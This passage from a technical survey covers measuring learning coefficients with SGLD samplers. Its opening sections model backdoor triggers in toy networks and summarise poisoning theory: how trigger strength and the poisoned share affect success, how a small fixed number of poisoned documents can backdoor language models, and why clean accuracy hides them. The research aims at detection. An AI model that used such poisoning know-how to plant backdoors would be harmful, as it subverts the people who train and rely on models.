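| a and b | Size of the response, ab | Estimate for a alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −358 |
| 0.32 | 0.10 | −1,020 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

The estimate drops sharply from 0, reaches its lowest point when the response is only a tenth of its final size, and becomes positive near the end of learning. The early drop could precede behavioural onset, unlike the late sign change in the one-weight model. But the drop reflects the growing gradient of the triggered loss, which one backward pass can measure with far less computation. A direct test would have to show that the LLC estimate provides information that the gradient does not.

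*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (2026) describes a similar dependence in a quadratic neuron, whose output is a linear function of the input plus a weighted square of one learned feature. Seddik and Seddik prove that if the feature's direction has no overlap with the trigger, the weight is exactly zero after training. If there is some overlap, poisoned data make the weight non-zero in proportion to it, at least when the poisoned share is small. The square can therefore help detect the trigger only if the feature overlaps with the trigger and the weight is non-zero.

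### How the poisoned share sets the trigger's weight

In the toy model, b always ends at 1, and the share of triggered inputs affects only how fast it gets there. In high-dimensional theories of backdoors, which treat networks or classifiers with many inputs and limited data, the final weight can also depend on that share.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study linear classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights. The data form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. An attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them by a trigger of strength α and gives them the other class's label. For squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the average weight that the classifier learns along the trigger direction is, to leading order,

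Pα / (Q + Rα²)

When the poisoned share is small, P and R are nearly proportional to it, while Q does not depend on it. For a weak trigger, the learned weight is therefore roughly proportional to the share times the trigger's strength. As the strength increases, the weight peaks and then declines, because a strong trigger needs only a small weight to produce the required output. By the formula, the strength at the peak scales as one over the square root of the share, and the weight at the peak scales as the square root of the share.

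Flynn and colleagues proved that the trigger weight also declines at high strengths for a wider class of losses, including the logistic loss. They found the same rise and fall in attack success when they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 5% of its images poisoned.

If the trigger is rare, a penalty on large weights can leave the triggered estimate negative at the end of training even though the backdoor works. Suppose training adds a penalty of δb²/2 to the toy loss, and one input in 10,000 is triggered. Then b settles at 0.01/(0.01 + δ). For δ = 0.001 this is about 0.91, so the network gives most of the planted response, but the triggered estimate is still about −12 when training ends. The estimate becomes positive only if δ is below about 0.00018.

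Seddik and Seddik ask how strong a trigger must be to succeed when a given share of the data is poisoned. Success depends on the share times the square of the trigger's strength if the model cannot adapt its features, and on the share times the fourth power of the strength if the model has a feature aligned with the trigger. If the share is cut by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong with an aligned feature.

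Their proof assumes that the feature aligns perfectly with the trigger. In experiments where gradient descent trained the feature too, its overlap with the trigger reached 60 to 95% of the maximum. They also trained small networks on image datasets and found that feature learning lowered the required strength at every share of poisoned data they tried.

This result helps explain why rare triggers can work, but it does not fully account for what Souly and colleagues found in language models, where 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. If the clean data grew twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stayed fixed, the fourth-power rule would still require a trigger about twice as strong, but their trigger, the word SUDO, does not get stronger. Both theories also describe the weights at the end of training, and neither predicts when a trigger forms or gives a learning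 coefficient.

### When trigger and clean behaviour share weights

In both theories, the classifier uses the same linear weights for the clean task and the trigger. It can do this because the two tasks mostly use different directions in weight space, even though every individual weight may contribute to both. Restricting the measurement to the whole weight vector would not separate the trigger from the clean task, so the separation would have to come from the data.

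Sharing can also be hard to detect from the network's behaviour. Seddik and Seddik prove that the change in clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so it is negligible for a rare trigger. The weights change in proportion to the share itself, but the effects on the two clean classes are opposite and cancel when averaged. Unchanged clean accuracy is therefore not evidence that the trigger left the clean task's weights unchanged.

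A second weight, p, adds sharing to the toy model by affecting the output on all inputs. The clean loss is hp²/2 and the triggered loss is h(p + b − 1)²/2. Both weights are 0 before learning. After learning, p is still 0 and b is 1, so b implements the trigger and p implements the clean behaviour. Each estimate below varies one weight and holds the other fixed.

| Evaluation data | b before | p before | b after | p after |
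| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triggered only | −1,494 | −1,494 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| One input in ten triggered | −126 | −14 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Clean only | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

Restricting the data is still useful, but only for comparing estimates on triggered and clean data. After learning, p and b have the same estimate on triggered data, so triggered data alone is not enough to identify b.

Locating the trigger before the network learns it is harder. On triggered data alone, the estimate is −1,494 for both weights, because moving p lowers the triggered loss just as well as moving b. Moving p would ruin the clean behaviour, but the triggered loss does not penalise that because it includes no clean inputs. A strongly negative estimate therefore shows only that a component could reduce the triggered loss, and training may use a different one.

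Adding clean inputs to the evaluation data restores the penalty. With one triggered input in ten, the estimate for b before learning is about nine times as negative as the estimate for p, and after learning, the estimate for b is still a measurable 0.30. At the training share of one in 10,000, the trigger would again be undetectable. An intermediate mixture is therefore worth measuring alongside purely triggered and purely clean data, although the best proportion depends on curvatures that are not known in advance.

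If a single weight had to be 0 on clean inputs and 1 on triggered ones, no mixture of the two would let it fit both. With equal curvatures and one triggered input in 10,000, training would leave the weight at 0.0001. The network would never learn the trigger, and the estimate on triggered data would stay near −1,494 throughout training. A persistently negative estimate could come from a network that failed to learn the trigger or, if training penalised large weights, from one with a working backdoor. Only a behavioural test would distinguish the two cases.

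## Sampler accuracy on networks with known coefficients

SGLD only approximates the exact draws that the toy calculations assumed. The most direct check is to run it on a network whose coefficient is already known. Deep linear networks are the most realistic models whose coefficients are known from theory.

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between:

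y = W_M · … · W₂ · W₁ · x

A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss is still highly degenerate because multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. This is the matrix version of doubling a and halving b.

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks that depends only on the width of each layer and the rank r of the correct overall matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output. Lau and colleagues applied the formula to randomly drawn networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers. They found that the coefficient falls with depth even though the number of weights rises, so an estimator that only tracked the number of weights would get these values wrong.

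### A case small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two weight matrices and layer widths H₀, H₁ and H₂. Write Δ for a layer's spare width, H − r, and S for the sum of the three spare widths. If no spare width is larger than the other two combined, Aoyagi's formula reduces to

λ = ½ · [ r(H₀ + H₂) − r² ] + ½ · (Δ₀Δ₁ + Δ₀Δ₂ + Δ₁Δ₂) − S²/8

plus 1/8 if S is odd. Suppose every width is 2 and the correct output is always zero, so r = 0. Each spare width is 2 and S is 6. The first term is 0, the second is 6 and the third is 4.5, which gives λ = 1.5. The network has eight weights, so an ordinary bowl would have a coefficient of 4. Shirodkar gives the same exact value, and reports that a shortcut based on the powers in the loss gets only as far as an upper bound of 2. If the correct matrix has rank 1 or 2 instead, the formula gives 2.

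Aoyagi's value is the lowest coefficient among all perfect settings of the weights, and a particular setting can have a higher one. In the example with r = 0, one perfect setting has W₁ equal to the identity matrix and W₂ equal to zero. Every matrix close to the identity is invertible, so the loss stays small only if all four entries of W₂ stay small. The local coefficient at this setting is therefore 2, compared with the formula's 1.5.

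### The first validations

The original tests of the estimator in 2023 recovered known coefficients only in toy models with two weights. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested it on deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. They chose the depth and widths at random, filled the matrices with random numbers, and gave each matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reduced. They used each network's own outputs as the correct answers, so the starting weights were an exact minimum of the loss. They then ran SGLD for 10,000 or 50,000 steps and used only the last tenth for the estimate.

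The estimates followed the theoretical values closely at every size. They remained accurate when Furman and Lau trained a network by gradient descent and estimated the coefficient at the weights it reached. The revised paper by Lau and colleagues includes the same experiments, so it is not a second confirmation. The results cover 54 networks in the largest size class, compared with 99 or 100 in most of the smaller ones. Compute limits and diverging chains both reduced the numbers, so the published accuracy partly reflects the exclusion of runs that failed.

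Furman and Lau also compared two slightly different quantities, a local coefficient measured at a randomly chosen minimum and Aoyagi's lowest value. They expected the two to be close but did not know whether they were. The hand-worked case proves that they can differ, but the close agreement suggests that the difference was small in most of these networks.

Furman and Lau's results are limited evidence about triggers because of the sampler settings they used. They chose the theoretical β, which puts nβ at about 8,700 or 72,000 for their datasets, and set γ to 1. At those values, the pull toward the trained weights hardly distorts the estimates. The settings that Wang and colleagues used for attention heads lower the estimate for w² from 1/2 to about 0.12, so Furman and Lau's results don't show that the sampler is accurate at those settings.

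Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with an older and slower method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. It uses the gradient on the full dataset and accepts or rejects each proposed step, which corrects the error from finite step size. On a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two methods gave nearly identical estimates for dataset sizes from 100 to 100,000. Both methods used the same step size and started from the same weights, so they could share an error, such as moving too slowly, and nobody knows the network's true coefficient to check the estimates against.

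Furman and Lau also ran an experiment closer to the problem of finding when a network learned a trigger. They trained linear networks from very small initial weights, which makes a network learn one direction of the correct matrix after another, so its rank climbs in steps. At each measured checkpoint they used the network's current outputs as the target. Unlike in the one-weight toy model, the estimate rose as the training loss dropped, because the layers multiply each other and the degeneracy changes with learning. They acknowledge that in a linear network the loss shows the same steps without any sampling.

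*Dead Directions* (2026) estimates the coefficient along a single direction of a small linear network, for which exact theory is available. Instead of sampling, it uses the rate at which the output's sensitivity to the weights fades near a degenerate point. When the experimenter controlled the approach to that point, the estimate was 0.253, compared with a predicted 0.25. Along the path that training took, the method recovered the rank but not the coefficients of individual directions.

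### Five samplers compared

A 2025 benchmark turned these networks into a standard test for samplers, partly because they can violate an assumption of the usual convergence proofs for SGLD. The proofs assume that the gradient does not grow too fast far from the minimum. The loss of a linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so this assumption fails whenever there is more than one layer.

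The networks came in four classes, named after their approximate number of weights.

| Class | Layers | Layer widths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| 1 million | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

For each class the researchers generated 100 networks and ran a single chain of 50,000 steps on each, discarding the first 90%. They kept γ at 1 and used β = 1/log n with a million examples. One batch of 100 estimates in the largest class took about 7 GPU hours. They repeated the test over a range of step sizes with five samplers:

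- plain SGLD
- RMSPropSGLD, which divides each weight's step size by a running average of the size of its recent gradients
- AdamSGLD, which does the same and also smooths the gradient itself over recent steps
- SGHMC, which gives the moving weights momentum and a fixed amount of friction
- SGNHT, which has momentum too, but adjusts the friction as it runs

The relative error was (λ̂ − λ)/λ, so an estimate 20% too low has an error of −0.2. Every sampler reached an average error of about zero at some step size. But a significant fraction of plain SGLD's chains diverged at the step sizes where its average error was about zero. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less from network to network. This advantage was clear in the larger classes but not at 100,000 weights.

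RMSPropSGLD also failed more visibly than AdamSGLD. Above a certain step size, its estimates jumped orders of magnitude above the maximum possible value, which is half the number of weights. AdamSGLD's estimates worsened gradually, with no obvious signs in the recorded losses. The researchers preferred the abrupt failure because a user who didn't know the true coefficient would notice it.

### Why adaptive step sizes help

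Plain SGLD uses one step size for every weight, and a step that suits a steep direction is far too small for a shallow one. For example, suppose a network has two independent weights with losses of 50w² and 0.0005w². At the benchmark's settings, exact sampling would give learning coefficients of about 0.50 for the first weight and 0.49 for the second. With a step size of 10⁻⁷, and ignoring minibatch noise, SGLD gives about 0.61 for the steep weight because each step overshoots slightly. It gives about 0.15 for the shallow weight because 50,000 steps are too few for that weight to spread out.

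A smaller step would fix the first error but worsen the second, and a step size above about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ would make the steep weight diverge. The example may also be a reason for some caution about the benchmark's main measure, since the average error could be zero if the sampler overestimates some directions and underestimates others.

Dividing by the typical gradient gives the steep weight a smaller step and the shallow weight a larger one. The curvatures in the example differ by a factor of 100,000. Once the samples have spread out, the typical gradients differ by the square root of that, about 316, so the adjustment reduces the imbalance in speed from a factor of 100,000 to about 316. The adjustment is made separately for each weight, so it is less effective when the steep directions are combinations of many weights.

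Furman and Lau had encountered an extreme version of this difficulty. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero, one can divide one layer's weights by a constant and multiply the next layer's by the same constant. This changes neither the output nor the true coefficient, but it makes the loss very steep in some directions and very shallow in others. When they adjusted the step sizes by hand to compensate, their estimates stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude.

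### Order and absolute value

Studies of training usually depend on whether one coefficient is higher than another, not on its exact value. The benchmark therefore also measured the share of network pairs that each sampler ordered correctly. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did better over a wider range of step sizes in the larger classes. These two samplers ordered networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed to estimate the coefficients accurately. A chain that moves too slowly underestimates every coefficient, but the order stays the same if it underestimates them all by a similar proportion.

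The ordering of the estimates was more robust than their absolute values in that sense, which supports Wang and colleagues' defence of their estimates. But the pairs were probably easier to order than those in a trigger experiment. In the largest class, one network might have 3 layers and another 35, with very different coefficients. The coefficients of neighbouring checkpoints from one run, or of a poisoned network and its clean twin, may differ by only a few per cent.

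In a later version of the benchmark, the size of the error depended on how degenerate the minimum was. The researchers compared the most degenerate minima, where the local coefficient equals Aoyagi's value, with less degenerate ones. They computed the coefficients of the less degenerate minima with a combinatorial method that is feasible only for smaller networks. Plain SGLD did well at the less degenerate minima but underestimated the coefficients at the most degenerate ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the coefficients at the less degenerate minima, and the researchers could not explain why. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall in these smaller networks.

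Both biases widen the estimated gap between a degenerate minimum and a less degenerate one. If learning a trigger makes a network less degenerate, either kind of sampler could therefore exaggerate the rise in the estimated coefficient. The direction of the change would still be right, but its size would be unreliable, and so would comparisons between estimates from different samplers.

### Known answers for restricted estimates

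All these tests used whole linear networks at exact minima, with the data that defined the minimum. A trigger experiment needs estimates for one component of a transformer, on selected data, at checkpoints that may not be minima. Linear networks could provide known coefficients for most of these conditions. The derivation below is a proposal, not a published test.

Suppose an experimenter freezes every layer except one, W. Let A be the product of the frozen layers after it and C the product of those before it. The output is A·W·C·x, which is linear in W, so the squared error is an exact bowl with some flat directions. The weight-restricted coefficient is half the number of curved directions:

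λ = ½ · rank(A) · (number of independent directions among the vectors C·x)

The second factor depends on the evaluation data, so the same formula covers data restriction. For instance, let both matrices of a two-layer network with widths of 2 be the identity, and let the correct output equal the input. The first input coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise.

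| Weights free to vary | Clean data | Triggered data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Column of W₁ that reads the trigger | 0 | 1 |
| All of W₁ | 1 | 2 |
| W₁ and W₂ | 1 | 2 |

If several layers stay free, they form a smaller linear network. Only the rank of a run of frozen layers matters, so the experimenter can replace the run with a layer boundary of that width and apply Aoyagi's formula to the resulting network. The chosen weights must be among the most degenerate minima, or the formula will give too low a value.

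With a single free layer, one can also calculate what a perfect sampler would return at any nβ and γ. For all of W₁ on triggered data, the settings of Wang and colleagues should give 0.46, although the true coefficient is 2. A sampler that returned 0.46 would therefore be working correctly, and the spring would account for the difference from 2. The calculation extends to checkpoints that are not minima. If the trigger column is zero, so that the network ignores the trigger, the estimate for that column should be about −12. A benchmark built this way could test whether samplers reproduce the misleading values expected midway through training as well as the correct ones at the end.

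Sampler accuracy can't yet be checked on transformers, because nobody has exact coefficients for attention heads trained on text. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) extends the theory from linear networks to three-layer networks with ReLU units, which might provide a first nonlinear test case. The 2025 benchmark included one attention head from a four-layer transformer, measured at checkpoints throughout training. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes than plain SGLD and fewer spikes in the loss, but without a true value for comparison, consistent curves could still be wrong.

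## How sampler settings and noise change the curves

To find when a network learned a trigger, an experimenter needs the shape of the LLC curve to be accurate more than its height. A sampler setting that multiplies the estimate by the same factor at every checkpoint doesn't move the peaks, but one that affects some checkpoints more than others can move a peak or create a false one. The table lists the usual biases for a checkpoint that is a minimum of the loss.

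| Setting | If too low | If too high | Can it move a peak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss weight nβ | Shallow directions count too little, so the estimate is too low | Samples move slowly and noise grows | Yes |
| Localization strength γ | Samples can leave the neighbourhood | The estimate is too low | Yes |
| Step size η | The chain stays near its start, so the estimate is too low | The chain overshoots, so the estimate is too high or diverges | Yes |
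| Draws per chain | The estimate is too low and noisy | Only the cost rises | Yes, until the chains settle |
| Burn-in | Early draws pull the estimate down | Fewer draws remain, so noise grows | Yes |
| Chains | Noise grows | Only the cost rises | Only by chance |
| Batch size | Noise grows, and the estimate can be too high | Only the cost rises | Yes |

### Loss weight and localization strength

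Suppose the loss around a minimum is a bowl with curvature κᵢ in direction i. Adding up the one-weight formula over all directions gives the estimate that a perfect sampler would return:

λ̂ = ½ · Σ κᵢ / (κᵢ + γ/nβ)

Here γ and nβ affect the estimate only through their ratio, γ/nβ. A direction whose curvature is much larger than this ratio adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate, and one whose curvature is much smaller adds almost nothing. The attention-head settings, γ = 200 and nβ = 30, give a ratio of about 6.7.

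This is enough to reverse the direction of a curve. For example, a component might have 100 directions of curvature 100 at one checkpoint and 400 directions of curvature 1 at a later one. Its true coefficient rises from 50 to 200, but with γ = 200 the estimate falls from 47 to 26. Lowering γ to 5 makes the estimate rise from 50 to 171.

When γ/(nβ) is far above every curvature, changing γ or nβ rescales the curve without changing its shape. The estimate is then about nβ/(2γ) times the total curvature, so it is no longer a good measure of degeneracy.

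*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports two experiments that show both outcomes with the same step size, γ and number of steps. One used a linear network of width 100 with a bottleneck of width r. The theoretical coefficient is 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². Both terms were 13 to 14% too small, so the curve kept its shape.

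The other experiment fitted polynomials of increasing degree. The estimates fell below the expected value of half the number of coefficients, and fell further when the inputs covered a narrower range. Lakkapragada suggests that different coefficients can produce the same function on a narrow range. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, and for degrees below 500, the 500 training points were enough to tell them apart.

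The spring is a more likely explanation. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the tenth power never exceeds 0.001, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss. If only that coefficient were varied, with γ = 1, the estimate would be about 0.00005 instead of 1/2, even with nβ = 1,000.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* provides the most direct test of γ, using networks that learn modular addition. The researchers took one trained model and changed only the sampler settings. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude, and at each step size they had a log-linear relationship with γ. The researchers attribute this to the volume the sampler can reach, which grows exponentially as γ decreases. They conclude that estimates are comparable only if the settings stay constant.

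Because the test used only the final model, it cannot show whether γ moves a peak during training. At the same study's usual settings, γ = 5 and nβ = 30, the LLC and the total curvature both peaked before the networks generalised and then declined. Once accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the curvature rose, which suggests that these settings did more than rescale total curvature.

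The evidence that nβ can move a feature of the curve comes from Wang and colleagues. In the original curve for their language model, the LLC fell from about step 6,500 to step 8,500. When they recomputed the curve on other datasets, this decrease flattened out on some and ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 on others. They suspect that a rise in nβ from 23 to 30, not the data, caused these changes. Most of the comparisons changed both nβ and the dataset, so they cannot show which was responsible.

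The formula makes the suspicion plausible. With γ fixed at 200, the change in nβ raises the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 by 26%, but raises it by only 2% for a direction with curvature 100. The effect can be larger away from a minimum, because the negative estimate produced by a pure slope grows with the square of nβ, which here means a 70% increase. If these contributions change at different times in training, changing nβ can move the step at which their sum turns. An experimenter who used different values of nβ for a poisoned run and its clean twin could therefore mistake a shift of a thousand steps for an effect of the trigger.

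Even without a spring, a finite nβ lowers the estimate when the volume formula contains a logarithm. The grokking study gives the approximation

λ̂ ≈ λ − (m − 1) / log(nβ)

where m − 1 is the power of the logarithm. For the product loss a²b² at the origin, m is 2. Cai calculated that exact sampling at nβ = 10,000 with a weak spring would give about 0.43 for this loss, not 1/2. In the detector-and-response example, the joint coefficient is 1/2 both when the target is no response and when the network has learned the trigger, but only the learned case has m = 1. A joint estimate could therefore rise although the coefficient had not changed. The grokking study recommends estimating at several values of nβ, plotting the results against 1/log(nβ) and extrapolating the line to zero.

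### Step size, draws and burn-in

SGLD takes steps of finite size, which spreads the samples too widely in steep directions. In a bowl of curvature κ, this multiplies the estimate by

1 / [ 1 − η(nβκ + γ)/4 ]

At the attention-head settings, where η = 0.001, the estimate for a weight with curvature 50 should be 0.44 but is 0.77. At curvature 100, it should be 0.47 but is 2.3. The true coefficient is 1/2 in both cases, so a network would appear to become three times as complex when its loss had only become steeper. Above a curvature of about 127, the chain diverges.

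Wang and colleagues estimated that the largest curvature of their whole model during training was roughly 5,000, but a single head may have much lower curvatures. The loss of a real network is also not exactly quadratic, so a chain can move to where the curvature is lower instead of diverging. The estimates may still depend strongly on step size in the steepest directions.

Cai checked the equivalent formula for his sampler on a loss of u². Doubling the step size raised the average estimate from 0.528 to 0.555, and the formula predicts 0.526 and 0.556.

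At the attention-head settings, a step size ten times smaller would almost remove the error, lowering the estimate at curvature 100 to 0.51. But the chain would move more slowly. In a direction that only the spring controls, 200 draws without burn-in would give about 75% of the proper average, compared with 97% at the original step size. Discarding the first 100 draws would raise the 75% to 94%.

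Slow movement also makes the draws less informative, because neighbouring draws are nearly the same. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average. In the same direction, four chains of 200 draws have an effective sample size of about 84 at the original step size and about 8 at the smaller one.

A slow chain can also bias the estimate upwards if it starts away from a minimum. Cai started a chain slightly off the minimum of u²v² and used the exact minimum loss as the baseline. With a step 500 times smaller than the one he eventually chose, the estimate was 3.3 instead of about 0.4, because the chain was still moving downhill.

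When the baseline is the checkpoint's own loss, the same slowness makes a negative estimate less negative. Too few draws or too little burn-in therefore lower the estimate after a network has learned a trigger but can raise it while the network is learning, which changes both the height and the shape of the curve.

### Batches and scarce triggered text

Each draw's loss is measured on a random batch of texts, so it varies with the batch as well as with the weights. Multiplying by nβ magnifies the errors from the choice of batch, but they are as likely to be positive as negative, so they make the curve noisier without shifting it.

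The loss on triggered text can be especially noisy during learning. Suppose a network responds correctly to half of the triggered texts, with a loss of 5 on those and 10 on the rest. The standard deviation of the loss across texts is then 2.5. With batches of 32 and nβ = 30, the resulting error in the estimate is about 13 for one draw and 0.47 for the average of 800 draws. The averaged error is as large as the estimate for the toy trigger weight after learning.

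The baseline can add a larger error. If the experimenter measures the checkpoint's loss on a separate set of 1,000 triggered texts, the error in the estimate is about 2.4. With 250 texts, it is about 4.7. Running more chains does not reduce this error, because every chain subtracts the same baseline. Using the same texts for the baseline and the draws cancels most of it, but with few texts the estimate then describes only those texts.

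Concentrating on the tokens just after the trigger makes the problem worse. If the errors of different tokens were independent, an average over 10 tokens would have ten times the standard deviation of an average over 1,000, and the experimenter would need a hundred times as many texts to compensate.

Small components are harder to measure for two reasons. First, at a well-sampled minimum with a weak spring, nβ times the excess loss has a variance of about λ across draws, so its standard deviation is about 10% of the estimate for a component with a coefficient of 100 and about 100% for one with a coefficient of 1. Second, batch noise depends on how much the texts differ, so it does not shrink with the component. An error of 0.47 is negligible for a coefficient of 100 but almost half the value of a coefficient of 1.

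Small batches also add random errors to the gradient. These add to the noise that SGLD injects deliberately, so the samples spread too far and the estimate rises. Averaging over more chains does not remove this bias, and the bias can change during training as the gradients of individual texts become more or less alike.

### Correcting a variance estimate for noise

Cai's variance-based estimate needs no baseline, but random errors in the losses no longer cancel, because they always increase a variance. With batches of 32, the half-learned trigger would add about 176 to an uncorrected variance estimate. This contribution disappears before and after learning, when the network treats all triggered texts alike. An uncorrected curve could peak midway through learning the trigger only because the network treats the triggered texts most differently at that point.

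The correction measures the noise by evaluating the same weights repeatedly:

1. Run SGLD from the checkpoint and stop at each draw that will count towards the estimate.
2. Choose N fresh batches that play no part in moving the weights, and compute the loss on each.
3. Record the mean of the N losses and their variance, s². The weights are the same for all N, so s² contains only noise.
4. At the end of the chain, compute the variance of the recorded means. It contains the real variation between draws plus noise averaging s²/N.
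5. Subtract the average of s²/N over the draws.
6. Multiply the result by (nβ)².

Cai proves that, for any given sampler path, this gives the right variance on average, even if the chain has not converged. The proof requires evaluation batches that are independent of one another and of the sampler's path. It also requires keeping negative variance estimates, because replacing them with zero raises the average.

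He tested the method on two losses, u² and u²v², with nβ = 10,000. He added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every evaluation and used N = 64. Although the noise is tiny, it adds 6.25 to the uncorrected variance estimate.

| Estimate | u² | u²v² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss, exact minimum known | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Average loss, lowest noisy loss as baseline | 11.0 | 11.0 |
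| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Both losses have a true coefficient of 1/2. At these settings, an accurate variance estimate should be about 0.55 for u² and 0.42 for u²v², so the corrected values are close to what they should be. Taking the lowest noisy loss as the baseline fails because the lowest of tens of thousands of draws is about 0.001 too low, and multiplying by nβ turns that into an error of about 10.

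The correction needs enough repeated evaluations. With N = 2, the estimate for u²v² was 1.8 ± 1.2, partly because Cai replaced negative results with zero in these tests.

### Five networks trained on handwritten digits

Cai then trained five small, fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). He ran five chains at every checkpoint and evaluated the loss at each draw on 512 batches of 64 images. The table gives averages over the five networks.

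| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss, checkpoint's loss as baseline | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss, lowest loss on the path as baseline | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss, lowest loss sampled at epoch 100 as baseline | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The top three rows use the same sampled losses, but the usual estimate rises while the other two fall, so the choice of baseline alone can determine whether a network appears to become more or less complex. The usual estimate became positive only between epochs 8 and 9, when the training loss had already fallen from 2.30 to about 0.24.

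Evaluation noise made up 55% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100. Between epochs 40 and 100, the noise contribution fell by about 290, while the uncorrected total fell by only 242. The corrected estimate therefore rose by 48, a rise that does not appear in the uncorrected curve. All five networks showed this pattern, with the corrected curve reaching its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49.

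Cai repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with the spring's width multiplied by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. (A width of h corresponds to γ = 1/h².)

| Width multiplier | Corrected estimate at epoch 40 | Corrected change, epochs 40–100 | Uncorrected change, epochs 40–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 65 | +5.5 | −346 |
| 1 | 180 | +48 | −242 |
| 2 | 463 | +101 | −8 |
| 4 | 840 | +53 | +76 |

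The early drop and late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width, but the estimate at epoch 40 grew thirteenfold across the widths. At the largest width the uncorrected variance rose as well, so noise hides the late rise only at some widths.

The cause of the rise is also unclear. The correction does not remove errors from step size, noisy gradients and slow movement, or the effect of a slope at the checkpoint. To examine the slope, Cai used the checkpoint's gradient to predict how the loss would vary along each path and subtracted that prediction. The late rise then disappeared on average at every width and remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. He does not treat this subtraction as a measurement of curvature, because the part he removed was strongly correlated with the rest. He describes the rise as a feature of his finite-scale measurement rather than a change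 in the learning coefficient.

The method also needs 32,768 image evaluations for each draw, and running that many triggered texts through a large language model would take a lot of compute. All five networks had the same architecture and dataset, so the results do not show how much noise to expect for an attention head or a trigger.

### Rejecting unstable settings

A learning coefficient cannot exceed half the number of free weights, so an estimate above that limit rules out the sampler setting that produced it. For a restricted estimate, the limit is half the number of weights in the component. One sampler in *From Global to Local* (2025), which benchmarks five samplers, exceeded the limit at large step sizes. A clearly negative estimate is less conclusive, because at a mid-training checkpoint it may reflect the slope of the loss rather than a bad step size.

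Other checks apply to the chains themselves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends plotting the loss at each draw to see whether it has stopped drifting, running four to eight chains, and reporting the effective sample size. Typical settings are 100 to 500 burn-in steps and 200 to 1,000 draws per chain. An estimate near zero can mean that the step size is too small for the chain to move, so it is not by itself evidence of a degenerate component.

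Researchers often choose sampler settings by judgement. Lakkapragada tuned the settings for each experiment "for stability", with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, but did not define stability. Cai chose the step size that gave the smallest spread between repeated runs on a toy loss whose minimum he knew. He then used it for the digit networks, but did not treat it as proof of convergence.

Cai also found that the typical distance each weight moved was within about 1% of the spring's width, as it would be if the loss had no effect on most directions. This shows that the chains had spread as far as the spring allowed, but not that they had sampled the few steep directions correctly.

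Another approach is to calibrate the sampler on a known case and then check whether small changes in its settings matter. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) did this for a related measurement, which predicts how removing a training example would change a network's losses. The researchers tuned the sampler by estimating the LLC of a linear network. They then varied γ from 0.01 to a million, β from 10 to 10,000 and the step size from 10⁻⁷ to 0.01, and compared the predictions with the results of retraining. The agreement changed smoothly with the settings.

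Most LLC estimates can't be checked against anything equivalent to retraining, and a stable chain can still be badly biased by a strong localization term, which pulls the chain back toward its starting point.

### Fixed settings or settings tuned for each checkpoint

Fixed settings keep the measurement the same throughout training. But a step size small enough for the steepest checkpoint may be too small for the others, and a ratio γ/nβ that suits late training may hide shallow directions early on. Tuning the settings at each checkpoint avoids these problems but adds changes to the curve that do not come from the network. For example, raising γ from 200 to 400 to stabilize sampling at one checkpoint would lower the estimate for a direction of curvature 10 from 0.30 to 0.21.

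Wang and colleagues faced the same dilemma with a different measure, the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold. A fixed threshold of 500 kept the definition constant but gave poor resolution early in training, when curvatures were low. A threshold of 7% of the largest curvature adapted to each checkpoint, but this changed the definition throughout training. Neither threshold recovered the stages they had found with other measures. For a bowl-shaped loss, γ/nβ acts as a soft threshold of the same kind, so LLC estimation involves the same choice between a fixed and an adaptive setting.

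Cai set the width of his spring in proportion to the typical size of the network's weights at each checkpoint, so the spring loosened if the weights grew between epochs 40 and 100. Judging by the difference between multipliers 1 and 2, weight growth of about 19% would be enough to produce the whole late rise in the corrected estimate.

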